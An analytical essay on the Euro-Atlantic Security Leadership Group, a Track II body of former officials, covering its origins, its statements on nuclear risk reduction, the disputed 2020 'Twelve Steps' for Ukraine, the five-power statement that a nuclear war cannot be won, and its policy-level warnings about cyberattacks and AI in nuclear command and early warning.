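# The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group on nuclear risk and artificial intelligence

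## The group, its origins and how it makes its statements

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) is an informal group of about fifty former senior officials and experts who develop proposals to reduce the risk of war, above all nuclear war, between Russia and the West. Its members come from the United States, Canada, Europe and Russia, though far fewer have been Russian since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The group has no legal status and speaks for no government. It mostly produces joint statements a few pages long, which members sign by name and usually release at the Munich Security Conference, a meeting of ministers, generals and security experts held each February.

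The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that sponsors the group, credits it with work on cyber threats to nuclear systems, norms for space, moratoria on nuclear testing, and fail-safe reviews, in which a state checks its own nuclear forces for ways a weapon could go off by accident or mistake. In February 2026 the group released *Support for Space Security and Stability*, a year after *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025).

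### A few basic terms

The EASLG is a Track II dialogue, the diplomatic term for talks in which former officials and experts from rival states do not speak for their governments. Negotiations between governments are called Track I. Participants in Track II talks can try out ideas that a serving minister could not raise without seeming to concede something. Many of them still know whom to contact in their own governments, but nobody has to act on what they agree.

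Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to order or prevent the use of its nuclear weapons. It includes early warning, the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a possible missile attack and judge whether it is real. How well early warning works determines a leader's decision time, the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment to respond before impact.

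The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states. China is the only one of the five recognised states outside the Euro-Atlantic region, so a purely Euro-Atlantic group can address the other four from within, but not China.

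### From a Carnegie commission to a leadership group

The EASLG grew out of the Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative, a commission launched in December 2009 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank that then had an office in Moscow. The commission had three co-chairs: Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German deputy foreign minister who chaired the Munich Security Conference; Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister; and Sam Nunn, a former United States senator. Salzman's account from inside the project, *The Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative*, describes its premise that Europe cannot be secure while Russia remains alienated from key parts of its security architecture, and while countries like Ukraine, Belarus and Georgia sit in a "grey zone" that no durable security treaty covers. The commissioners proposed an inclusive "security community", which they defined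 as an undivided space without opposing blocs, in which states would settle disputes "without recourse to military force or the threat of its use".

They hoped that work on joint missile defence would lead to wider progress. American plans for missile defences in Europe were then one of Russia's chief grievances against NATO, and the co-chairs argued that a shared system would both meet a real threat and remove the grievance. Salzman reports that the commission thought a lack of political will was a bigger obstacle than engineering. It appointed a working group, which proposed real-time data exchange between NATO and Russia, joint operational centres, and exercises. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a former director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency and a former chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces drew up the architecture together.

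The commission released its final report in Munich on 3 February 2012. The Carnegie Endowment's *A New Euro-Atlantic Security Community* (2012) lists six areas for action, including missile defence, longer warning and decision time, protracted conflicts and the Arctic, and says that all 26 members supported the report. Their agreement seems to have had limits. Perry, in *The Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative*, a sequel to Salzman's account, notes that eleven outside experts wrote the paper on shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that Carnegie presented it as their work, not the commission's.

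Officials in Munich responded warmly to the initiative. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, said it "holds great promise for us all if we heed the words that it contains", and NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, called the consensus an inspiration. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, welcomed the discussion but said the devil was in the details. NATO and Russia never built the joint system, and Perry, who is otherwise sympathetic, concedes that constructive efforts by the same policy-makers "have not necessarily been forthcoming" and that press interest was hard to sustain.

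The three co-chairs went straight on to a second project, a Track II dialogue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative opened at the same Munich conference. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, joined them as a fourth co-chair. The group held further meetings in Washington, Moscow and Paris and issued its report in spring 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Building Mutual Security in the Euro-Atlantic Region*. The European Leadership Network, a body of former officials that Browne convened, dates the report to 3 April 2013 in its notice of the *Building Mutual Security in the Euro-Atlantic Region Report*.

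*Building Mutual Security in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (Browne, Ischinger and colleagues, 2013) already contains much of the EASLG's later thinking. It starts from the fact that the United States and Russia each keep hundreds of missiles ready for prompt launch and able to hit their targets in under thirty minutes. Each does this because the other does, and this readiness pushes both towards launching on warning, before the first missile lands, and so towards deciding in haste on faulty data. The paper proposed lengthening decision time in stages. American submarines could stay far enough from Russia to raise missile flight times from a feared 10 to 15 minutes to at least 25. Within five years each side could cut the warheads on daily alert to several hundred, with the rest needing days, weeks or longer to return to readiness, and after 10 to 15 years no country would keep any on prompt launch.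 Browne and colleagues admitted that nobody could verify the submarine pledge, because submarines at sea are hard to monitor, and offered it as a declaration of good faith.

The four co-chairs also wrote that heads of state or government had to mandate the dialogue themselves, because no institution or forum was likely to succeed in developing a new approach without such a mandate. Leaders would first appoint an informal "Contact Group" to recommend principles, participants and priorities, and might later create a standing Euro-Atlantic Security Forum to carry out what they agreed. Less than a year before Russia seized Crimea, the co-chairs wrote that the region no longer faced the threat of a devastating conventional or nuclear conflict, though they warned that stability could break down.

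The name "Leadership Group" came later. In February 2015, when more than 5,000 people had died in the conflict in Ukraine, Browne, Ivanov and Nunn published an op-ed, *Securing the Euro-Atlantic Community*, calling for a "Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group" with a personal mandate from heads of state or government and their foreign ministers. It would have brought together representatives of about nine states, including Russia and Ukraine, as well as the European Union, NATO and other organisations. They said that direct ties to Barack Obama, Vladimir Putin and European leaders would set it apart from existing arrangements.

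The EASLG has the name of the group originally proposed but lacks its mandate, a serious handicap by the argument its founders made in 2013.

No founding date is on record, but it is reasonably clear that preparation for the group began in 2015 and that it has met as such since 2016. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank that Ivanov led and the Russian state helped to found, reported an expert meeting on 28 and 29 July 2015 about setting the group up. In March 2016 experts met in Brussels, still to discuss what the council called "the formation" of the group. A later notice, *The Fourth Meeting of the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group*, counts the group's meetings from 2016 and places the fourth in London in June 2018. The sponsors date their joint work a little earlier. In February 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Recommendations to Improve Security and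 Reduce Nuclear Risks* gave its length as three years, and a year later the Munich Security Conference's *Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group releases joint statements* gave it as four.

### Sponsors and co-conveners

Four organisations sponsored the group: the European Leadership Network, the Munich Security Conference, the Russian International Affairs Council and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A leading figure from each was among the original co-conveners, the people who lead the group and sign its statements first.

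| Co-convener | Earlier public office | Post in a sponsoring organisation | Period as co-convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Des Browne | UK defence secretary | Chair of the European Leadership Network and vice chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2020) | From the start |
| Wolfgang Ischinger | German deputy foreign minister | Chairman of the Munich Security Conference, later head of its foundation | From the start |
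| Igor Ivanov | Russian foreign minister | President of the Russian International Affairs Council (2015) | From the start; absent by 2024 |
| Sam Nunn | US senator | Co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2020) | From the start |
| Ernest Moniz | US energy secretary | Co-chair and chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2020) | By February 2020 |
| Christine Wormuth | US secretary of the army | President and chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) | By 2026 |

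The sponsors' websites are inconsistent about Ivanov. The European Leadership Network's *Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group* still lists him and his council, but it is most likely an old text that nobody has updated, because it leaves out Moniz, who was a co-convener by 2020, and its wording almost exactly matches the descriptions of 2018 and 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's current description names Wormuth and not Ivanov. He was already off the list by the 2024 statement, *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition*, which Browne, Ischinger, Moniz and Nunn led.

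### The "Twelve Steps" and what a signature means

The case that went worst shows most clearly how the group produces a statement and how much a signature on one means. On 14 February 2020, as the Munich conference opened, the group released the *Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine and the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2020). By then, Russia and the separatists it backed had been fighting Ukraine in the eastern Donbas region for six years, and more than 13,000 people had died. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 had failed to end the war.

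Most of the steps were modest. The signatories wanted to restore a joint Ukrainian-Russian centre for monitoring the ceasefire, which Russian officers had left in December 2017. They also wanted more checkpoints for civilians, a search for the missing, mine clearance, and the removal of disused radioactive sources from a region with about 1,200 sources in all. In step 10, they repeated the 2013 call for a dialogue on "mutual security" mandated by political leaders, and offered the EASLG as a foundation for it.

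Two steps gave particular offence. Step 8 called for a process to define how specific actions under the Minsk agreements "could lead to corresponding changes in sanctions". Step 12 called for a national dialogue in Ukraine about identity, covering history, language and minorities, that would try to engage the views of neighbours, "especially Poland, Hungary, and Russia".

More than 25 participants, including outside experts, worked on the text for six months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fact Sheet on "Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine"*. The European Leadership Network's *Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine and the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2020) lists 46 signatories from 13 countries, so many of them probably only signed it. Fifteen were American, four Russian and three Ukrainian. Nine held posts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative or advised it. The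 signatories included two former supreme commanders of NATO forces in Europe, Philip Breedlove and James Stavridis, and a former head of British intelligence, John Scarlett. A version that the group updated on 19 February lists 45 names, omitting the retired German general Erich Vad, and gives no reason for the change.

Each signatory signed the whole text and listed the offices they had held, or in some cases still held. Nobody recorded a reservation about any individual step, so at least publicly they all endorsed all twelve. They did not sign on behalf of their governments. One of the Ukrainian signatories, Oleksiy Semeniy, had advised the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council until the month before, yet Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the text did not match the country's official position and called it "a private initiative", as the journalist Oleksiy Matsuka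 recounts in *The 12-Step Plan*.

It was less clear whether a signature committed the sponsors. In 2013 the co-chairs stated in their report that the views were their own and not those of their institutions. In 2020 the text appeared on the Munich conference's website, signed by the man who ran the conference, and Matsuka thinks the organisers made it look like the conference's position by publishing it this way. It disappeared from the site a few hours later. The site also dropped a line that named the conference as a co-author and supporter, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Controversial Munich plan for Donbas taken off Security Conference site*. On the evening of 15 February the text returned alongside criticism of it, under the heading *Controversial debate about proposals towards advancing the solution of the Ukraine crisis*.

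The first full critique came the same day as the statement, from 29 American former officials and experts, including Wesley Clark, another former NATO supreme commander. In the Atlantic Council's *Flawed peace plan for Ukraine doesn’t pass muster* (2020), they called most of the steps constructive. They objected above all to the opening words, "the conflict in and around Ukraine", because these hid the fact that Russia had started the conflict by seizing Crimea and then sending arms, money and soldiers into the Donbas. They argued that easing sanctions gradually would undercut the European Union's position that Russia must first carry out the Minsk agreements in full. They also argued that the identity dialogue reflected Moscow's story of a divided Ukraine in a civil war and invited Russia to help define Ukraine.

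Ukrainians were harsher. A statement of 17 February in the Atlantic Council's *How Kyiv views the 12 step plan* (2020) carries 81 numbered signatures, three of them from organisations and the rest from individuals, including former ministers and the Crimean Tatar leader Mustafa Dzhemilev. They saw no point in discussing the substance at all. Russia simply had to stop its aggression and withdraw, and the world should strengthen sanctions until it did. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained in Munich of others trying to settle the war behind Ukraine's back: "I just want to remind you that you can ask us." The quarrel grew ugly enough that Moniz and Kempe, in *Joint Statement from Nuclear Threat Initiative Co-Chair and CEO Ernest J. Moniz*, jointly condemned threats of violence against people who had signed either the EASLG's statement or the American reply to it. (Frederick Kempe headed the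 Atlantic Council.)

The group replied in its fact sheet that critics had mistaken the statement for a comprehensive peace plan. It described the statement as a "menu" of steps that governments could take individually or in any combination to support the existing talks.

That fairly answers the complaint that the steps would not end the war, since nobody had said they would. It also somewhat weakens the Ukrainian demand for withdrawal first, because clearing mines and tracing missing people need not wait for a settlement. The Ukrainian statement contains some careless errors about the text. It puts "revise Ukraine's national identity" in quotation marks, though that phrase appears nowhere in the twelve steps, and it describes a special trade regime between the Donbas and Russia, whereas the EASLG had suggested exploring free trade for Ukraine as a whole with both Russia and the European Union.

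On sanctions, though, the "menu" defence makes matters worse. If governments may pick any step alone, they may pick step 8 and gradually ease sanctions while Russian forces stay in the Donbas, which is what the American critics feared. The defence doesn't help with the identity dialogue either, which is just as intrusive when it is optional. The fact sheet doesn't address Zelenskyy's complaint, and the three Ukrainian signatories only partly meet it, since none of them spoke for his government. The fact sheet quotes the American critics' remark that most of the steps were constructive but omits their next sentence, which begins "Several are problematic".

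The group also did not answer the objection to the opening sentence. The Americans suspected that the sentence had been written in "Kremlin-friendly terms" to win the signatures of prominent Russians. This is plausible on its face, since a former Russian foreign minister and a retired Russian general would hardly have signed a text that opened with the seizure of Crimea. But without such signatories, the EASLG would have been another group of Westerners writing to their own governments.

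## Its call to affirm that a nuclear war cannot be won, and the war in Ukraine

In the summer of 2020, the EASLG asked for much less than it had in the "Twelve Steps" six months earlier. The Munich Security Conference's *Statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group*, with 47 signatories from 16 countries, asked the leaders of states with nuclear weapons to reinforce the old principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Its only other request was that the United States and Russia extend New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces.

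### The sentence and what it leaves open

Ronald Reagan used these words in a radio address in April 1982 (Reagan Library 1982). He was speaking to Americans who feared nuclear war, and told those protesting against it, "I'm with you". He said that every president of the nuclear age had had to recognise this, so he can hardly have meant it as a change of policy.

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won in the joint statement from their Geneva summit. In the same paragraph, they stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, nuclear or conventional, and pledged not to seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985). According to the National Security Archive (2005), after the summit Gorbachev repeatedly emphasised the anti-war language and played down their quarrel over Reagan's planned missile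 defences in space, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had not given up those defences.

The sentence claims that no side could win a nuclear war and concludes that one must never be fought. It does not address owning nuclear weapons, threatening to use them, or using them first. A leader can accept it and still conclude that he needs a frightening arsenal to deter anyone from starting such a war. The word "war" is also ambiguous, since someone who fired a single weapon as a warning could claim to be preventing a nuclear war rather than fighting one.

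The journalist John Gittings (2022) finds this incoherent. In *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, he argues that a deterrent threat is either a bluff, which somebody may call, or a genuine threat to do what must "never" happen. I don't think this argument succeeds as it stands, because a threat can make it less likely that anyone has to carry it out.

This means the sentence is compatible with deterrence only while deterrence works, and it would give a leader no guidance once deterrence had failed.

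### The group's case for repeating it

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group argued its case most fully in *Advancing Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2021), which began with how a nuclear war would probably start. In 2020 the signatories had called a "fateful error" the most likely cause. The 2021 paper opened with the summer of 1914, when European leaders went in roughly a month from an assassination to a general war that none of them wanted.

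By 2021 Russian and Western officials were barely talking, which reduced their chances of catching an error. The group doubted that they could start again by themselves, because ideas rarely come from within governments in such a climate. It thought leaders would have to move first, as in the mid-1980s, when joint statements of principle gave officials a foundation for re-engaging and, eventually, for progress on arms control. The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won had the added advantage that Washington and Moscow had already agreed to it once.

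The group's second argument concerned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. The group thought reaffirming the principle would signal these states' commitment to build on past disarmament, and that a statement by all five would be especially powerful. Later in 2021 its co-conveners made this case with leaders of the European Leadership Network, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Their joint appeal, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Leadership Groups Call on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom*, cites the treaty's preamble on the devastation of nuclear war and the need for "every effort" to avert it.

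The historical premise is the weakest. At Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed to speed up arms talks and endorsed the idea of halving their nuclear arsenals. The National Security Archive considers those agreements, and what the two sides learned, the most significant results of the summit. The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won may have helped, or it may only have reflected a decision the two leaders had already made to deal with each other.

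### Decision time

The comparison with 1914 was also about speed. Leaders then had weeks, while a leader facing a missile attack has minutes. If Russia launched a missile at the United States, satellites would have to detect the launch, radars track the missile, analysts judge whether the warning was real, and officers reach the president. If the president wanted to retaliate before impact, the order would also have to reach the crews in time for them to launch. The president would have only the time these steps don't take up to make a decision.

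The co-chairs' 2013 report gives flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 10 to 15 minutes for one from a nearby submarine. As an illustration, suppose that detecting and assessing the launch and reaching the president take five minutes, and that carrying out the order takes another five. The president would then have 20 minutes to decide if the missile was land-based, but only zero to five if it came from the submarine. The proposed submarine pledge, with its 25-minute flight time, would allow 15. Halving a 30-minute flight would remove three-quarters of the decision time, because the other steps would still take ten minutes.

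These pressures are greatest for a leader who plans to respond before the missile lands. A leader who trusts that enough submarines would survive can wait, so giving up plans to launch on warning might gain more time than any new technology. The group did not make that argument in 2021.

It did call longer decision time "a common conceptual goal" linking its near-term and long-term steps. The attraction is easy to see. Rivals who agree on little else can each want more time for their own leader, and each is also safer if the other side's leader isn't rushed. Several of the eight steps serve this goal directly:

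- **A ban on intermediate-range missiles.** American and Russian land-based missiles of this class can arrive with little warning. The group feared that either side might come to expect a sudden strike on its leadership and command system, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. The ban would start in the Euro-Atlantic region and would need verification.
- **A joint data exchange centre.** In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre for sharing early-warning data and launch notifications. The group wanted to bring in all of NATO, possibly through a virtual centre, and later perhaps China. Staff from the different countries would work together daily.
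- **Fail-safe reviews and cyber rules.** States would look for ways to lengthen warning and decision time in their own systems, and would agree not to attack each other's early warning.

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group also wanted crisis-management talks limited to day-to-day military incidents, as it had in *Support for Crisis Management Dialogue and Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2019). It repeated its older request for a wider dialogue mandated by political leaders.

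The proposal that Washington and Moscow limit themselves to 1,400 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2021 fits the goal less well, because a lower ceiling does not by itself give leaders more time to decide. It was also very modest. In March 2021 the United States had 1,357 such warheads and Russia had 1,456, so only Russia would have had to remove any, and it would have had to remove just 56. The group called the pledge's value symbolic.

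### The five leaders' statement

The co-conveners sent the June 2021 text to more than 30 leaders, ministers and senior officials a week before a series of summits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *US-European-Russian EASLG Members Issue Recommendations for Strategic Stability*. On 16 June, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won. Putin and Xi Jinping followed on 28 June with a looser version of the statement. Gittings notes that China's foreign ministry left this version out of its summary.

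When APLN (2021), the Asia-Pacific network, appealed to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, that autumn, both had still declined to join in affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won. According to a European Leadership Network commentary that Gittings quotes, Britain and France were arguing in private that the affirmation would change nothing because their policy already implied it, but also that it would bring pressure for reforms they did not want.

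On 3 January 2022 all five leaders affirmed the sentence together for the first time. In the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), they called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their "foremost responsibilities". They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which settled the old ambiguity in favour of deterrence. They also promised to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, and repeated that they were not targeting their weapons at any state.

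The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) describes consistent advocacy since 2017, directly and through the EASLG, and points out that Biden and Putin's statement reflected three of the group's priorities: the sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, talks on strategic stability, and further arms reductions. The last two would probably have been on any agenda that summer. The sentence is better evidence of the group's influence, because it had gone unused for decades before a fairly small circle of organisations campaigned for it. Several of the Initiative's senior experts had also just joined the Biden administration, which gave the Initiative's ideas an obvious route into government.

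The January statement is harder to credit to the group. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from the PIR Center in Moscow, reports that Russia's foreign ministry said Russia had initiated it. Gittings suspects that the five wanted to counter the appeal of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they all opposed and which had come into force a year earlier. These explanations are compatible. The campaign probably helped to revive the sentence, but there is no public evidence that it led the five leaders to issue their joint statement.

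### The invasion and the worth of the words

Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Horovitz and Stolze (2023), in a chronology of the war's nuclear rhetoric, record Putin's warning that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences they had "never seen". Such rhetoric came and went afterwards, and they describe Moscow as silent on the subject in January 2023 and back "in full force" by March.

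Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who had signed the 2021 appeal, criticized the January statement even before the invasion. In Scoop's *In Open Letter, Prominent Leaders Urge Nations To Adopt Policies*, he called it "just empty rhetoric" unless the five states that issued it also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

Strictly, though, Russia did not break the sentence by invading, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and Russia did not fire any. The sentence failed to restrain Russia largely because it had never forbidden such an invasion. Putin's warning is much harder to reconcile with the line that followed, because a state that uses its arsenal to keep others from helping the country it has attacked is protecting its own aggression rather than deterring aggression.

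The statement's defenders expect less of it. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, thought it banal for the five to say that nuclear war is bad, but worrying if they could not say even that. Gittings had doubts about the statement but thought critics could use it, because any interviewer could now ask a defence secretary or foreign minister how it squared with being prepared to use nuclear weapons.

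On 14 March 2022 the group's five co-conveners, including former Russian foreign minister Ivanov, quoted the January sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and called for a ceasefire to end the "unacceptable and unjustifiable loss of human lives". They did not say who had started the war (Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, 2022). *Russian Former Foreign Minister Calls for Ukraine Ceasefire*, a news report reposted by Portside, also noted this omission and took Ivanov's signature as a possible sign of unease in Russia's foreign-policy establishment.

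Two of the co-conveners, Moniz and Nunn, were much blunter without Ivanov. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz, Sam Nunn, and Joan Rohlfing*, issued with Rohlfing as then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, condemned an "unjustified military attack", called on Putin to stop it, and described his warning as an implicit nuclear threat. Ivanov's name may have given the joint appeal some weight in Moscow, but it did not hold Putin to the standard he had endorsed in January, while the Americans' statement at least tried to hold him responsible.

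### The Russians leave

The signatory lists show how quickly Russian participation shrank.

| Statement | Signatories from Russia |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Igor Ivanov; Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired general; Andrey Kortunov and Ivan Timofeev, both of the Russian International Affairs Council |
| February 2023 | Igor Ivanov |
| February 2024 | Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network; Aleksandra Khramova of the Ukrainian Education Hub in Greece |
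| February 2025 | Khramova; Gryazin also signed, with no country beside his name |
| February 2026 | Khramova, under "Russia/Greece"; Gryazin also signed, under the United Kingdom |

Ivanov was one of 39 people who signed the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear “Fail-Safe”* (2023). Neither he nor the group appears to have given a public reason for his absence a year later. He was still president of the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow at that point. The council announced on 31 March 2026 that he was stepping down early at his own request, and its notice of his replacement by Dmitry Trenin does not mention the EASLG.

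Neither of the two later signatories signed as a former Russian minister or general, or on behalf of a Moscow institution. In 2025 the group added signatories from China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia, who broadened its reach but could not replace its lost connections in Moscow.

### From steps back to principles

The February 2024 statement, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was gloomier and much less specific than its predecessor of 2021. Mutual security, the signatories wrote, seemed further away than at any time in 30 years, with Russia and the West "decoupling" from each other. Instead of eight steps they offered seven principles:

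1. Restore communication, first to manage instability and later to agree on where states want to be in, for example, ten years.
2. Pursue existential common interests, such as preventing nuclear use and further proliferation, and keep this work apart from other quarrels as far as possible.
3. Recognise how Asia, the Middle East and the Global South see security.
4. Take a "multi-basket" approach that deals with security, humanitarian, economic and political concerns together.
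5. Increase leaders' decision time.
6. Manage emerging technologies.
7. Increase accountability, transparency and predictability.

Most of these come from the six principles of 2021. The third and fourth are new, as is the word "accountability". The second and fourth are in some tension, since the second separates nuclear risk from other disputes and the fourth joins security to politics and economics. The second also needs a willing partner, and a government that finds nuclear fear useful in a war has a reason to refuse that separation.

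Although Ivanov did not sign, the signatories still wrote of "the war in Ukraine" and did not say that Russia had invaded. A wish for prominent Russian signatures, which American critics suspected in 2020, does not explain this wording very well. Habit, or a wish to keep dialogue with Russia possible, seems at least as likely.

### Testing, outer space and the end of New START

In 2025 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group asked all nuclear-armed states to reaffirm their moratoria on explosive nuclear tests. Only North Korea had carried out such tests since 1998. The group argued that a test by almost any country would lead others to follow. It also feared for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because states had linked the treaty's extension in 1995 to concluding a test ban. It suggested that the United States, Russia and China could build confidence by being more open about activities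 at their test sites. A year later it was still warning that one or more states might resume testing.

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's other new concern was outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the group thought even this commitment was at risk. In 2026 it linked space to its older concerns about warning and decision. Satellites detect launches and carry crisis communications, so interfering with them, even by accident, could make a crisis on earth worse. Most of the group's seven points restate the treaty's principles, such as peaceful use and the ban on claims of sovereignty. The group also wanted new norms for space traffic and anti-satellite weapons, and proposed that Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, organise talks that would include China, India and commercial operators.

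In early 2021 Biden and Putin extended New START for five years, which kept the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side. In June 2021 the group called for a successor before the extension ran out. American and Russian officials held talks on 28 July and 30 September, but the third round, in January 2022, was about Russia's military activity near Ukraine, according to *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2022). By February 2023 the group was asking the two governments to restore the dialogue "irrespective of current circumstances".

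In 2025 the group scaled back its request, asking only that Washington and Moscow give an assurance before New START expired that they would not exceed their current levels. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, so there was no longer a legal limit and any restraint was voluntary.

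## Its warnings about cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command and decision-making

New START limited how many warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, but such limits can't rule out a launch by mistake. In 2018 the EASLG began warning that a cyberattack could cause one, and in 2021 it added AI to the warning. It usually wrote only a sentence or two about AI, so changes in the wording are the best guide to what it feared.

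### From false warnings to AI

The first of these warnings was EASLG's *Statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (Addressing Cyber Threats)* (17 February 2018). The signatories feared that hackers could create a false warning of a missile attack or get into nuclear command and control. They also feared that a cyberattack on a civilian site might help thieves steal nuclear material or cause a "Fukushima-like disaster".

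The EASLG's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats*, dated 15 February 2019, describes three dangers of cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. A state might fire because of a false warning, someone might launch a weapon without authority, or a government might lose confidence that its deterrent would work. It adds that even an unintentional intrusion could start a crisis if the other side took it as preparation for destroying its ability to retaliate. This is a serious problem for spies, because someone who only wants to read a rival's messages needs much the same access as someone who wants to block them, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends.

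The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group first mentioned AI in June 2021, when it expressed concern that evasive hypersonic missiles and "robotic nuclear torpedoes" could leave leaders less time to decide. It wrote that combining such weapons with AI might mean humans were no longer "in" or "on" the decision-making loop, especially when a state was responding to an attack, real or imagined. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine carries it out. A human on the loop supervises the machine and can step in to stop it, but this is a weak safeguard if the machine acts faster than the supervisor can follow.

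The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group did not mention AI in February 2023. A year later, in a statement published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it mentioned AI again, alongside cyber and hypersonic capabilities that can "dangerously compress decision time". In 2025 the group wrote that cyber threats and AI had "compounded the risk of nuclear conflagration", but did not explain how.

In February 2026, the EASLG and four other organisations issued *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), in which the signatories first named the areas where AI might do harm: attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making. In 2021 they had feared machines acting without people, but the 2026 list also covers AI that misinforms the people making decisions. That is harder to guard against, because a president who personally gives every order may still give one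 based on false information.

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's warnings about cyberattacks also grew stronger. In 2023 it saw a "potential" for adversaries, including non-state actors, to disrupt nuclear command and early warning. By 2026 it said these adversaries "now possess the capability" to do so. It gave no example, and this is a very strong claim to make about non-state actors without one.

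### Rules of the road for cyberattacks

The group proposed cyber-nuclear "rules of the road", understandings between states not to mount cyberattacks on each other's nuclear systems. In 2018 it would accept informal understandings. In 2019 it wanted talks to begin between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China, with measures to verify any agreement. By 2021 its proposed rules prohibited cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, command-and-control structures and early-warning systems.

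The case for such rules is that disabling a nuclear rival's early warning systems also endangers the attacker, because a government that can't see whether missiles are coming may assume they are. The group argued that if both sides trusted that nobody would attack these systems, they would be less afraid of losing them at the start of a crisis and would have more time to decide.

The victim of a cyberattack often doesn't know who launched it. Hackers can work through computers in other countries or imitate another state's methods, and investigators may need weeks to identify them when a leader has only minutes to respond. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes talks in which American and Chinese experts considered third parties who might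 stage an attack to provoke a conflict. Blaming the wrong state could be disastrous. In 2018 the United States said it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a phrase that Su and colleagues take to include cyberattacks.

Verification is even harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state can write malicious code in secret and copy it easily. It would have to open its most sensitive systems to a rival to show that they contained no such code. If it accused the rival of cheating, it might have to reveal how it had detected the intrusion. The group asked for verification measures in 2019 but did not suggest any.

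It is also unclear which systems count as nuclear. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group noted in 2026 that some space systems serve both military and civilian users. An army that disabled a satellite to hamper conventional forces might also unintentionally damage a nuclear warning system.

Some states will also want to keep the option of attacking. Su and colleagues describe "left-of-launch" operations, which target an enemy's nuclear command before it can fire. They also report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. The proposed rules would not have covered physical attacks like these, and Ukraine would not have been a party to an agreement among the nuclear powers. Still, the attacks suggest that a country fighting for its survival won't treat early-warning systems as off limits.

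The rules might still be worth having, because a government could order its own hackers to stay out of a rival's nuclear systems even if nobody else could check. This would prevent some of the accidental intrusions that worried the group in 2019, though it would do little against a government that meant to cheat. The group dropped the proposal from its statements after 2023 without giving a reason.

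### The argument about AI

The group never set out its argument about AI step by step. Pieced together from its statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. States will build AI into attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making.
2. This AI can make mistakes, or an adversary can deceive it, in ways that its operators won't notice in time.
3. Leaders in a hurry will rely on it anyway.
4. Mistaken use of nuclear weapons therefore becomes more likely.

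The conclusion also depends on the group's unstated assumption that AI will cause more dangerous errors than it prevents. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

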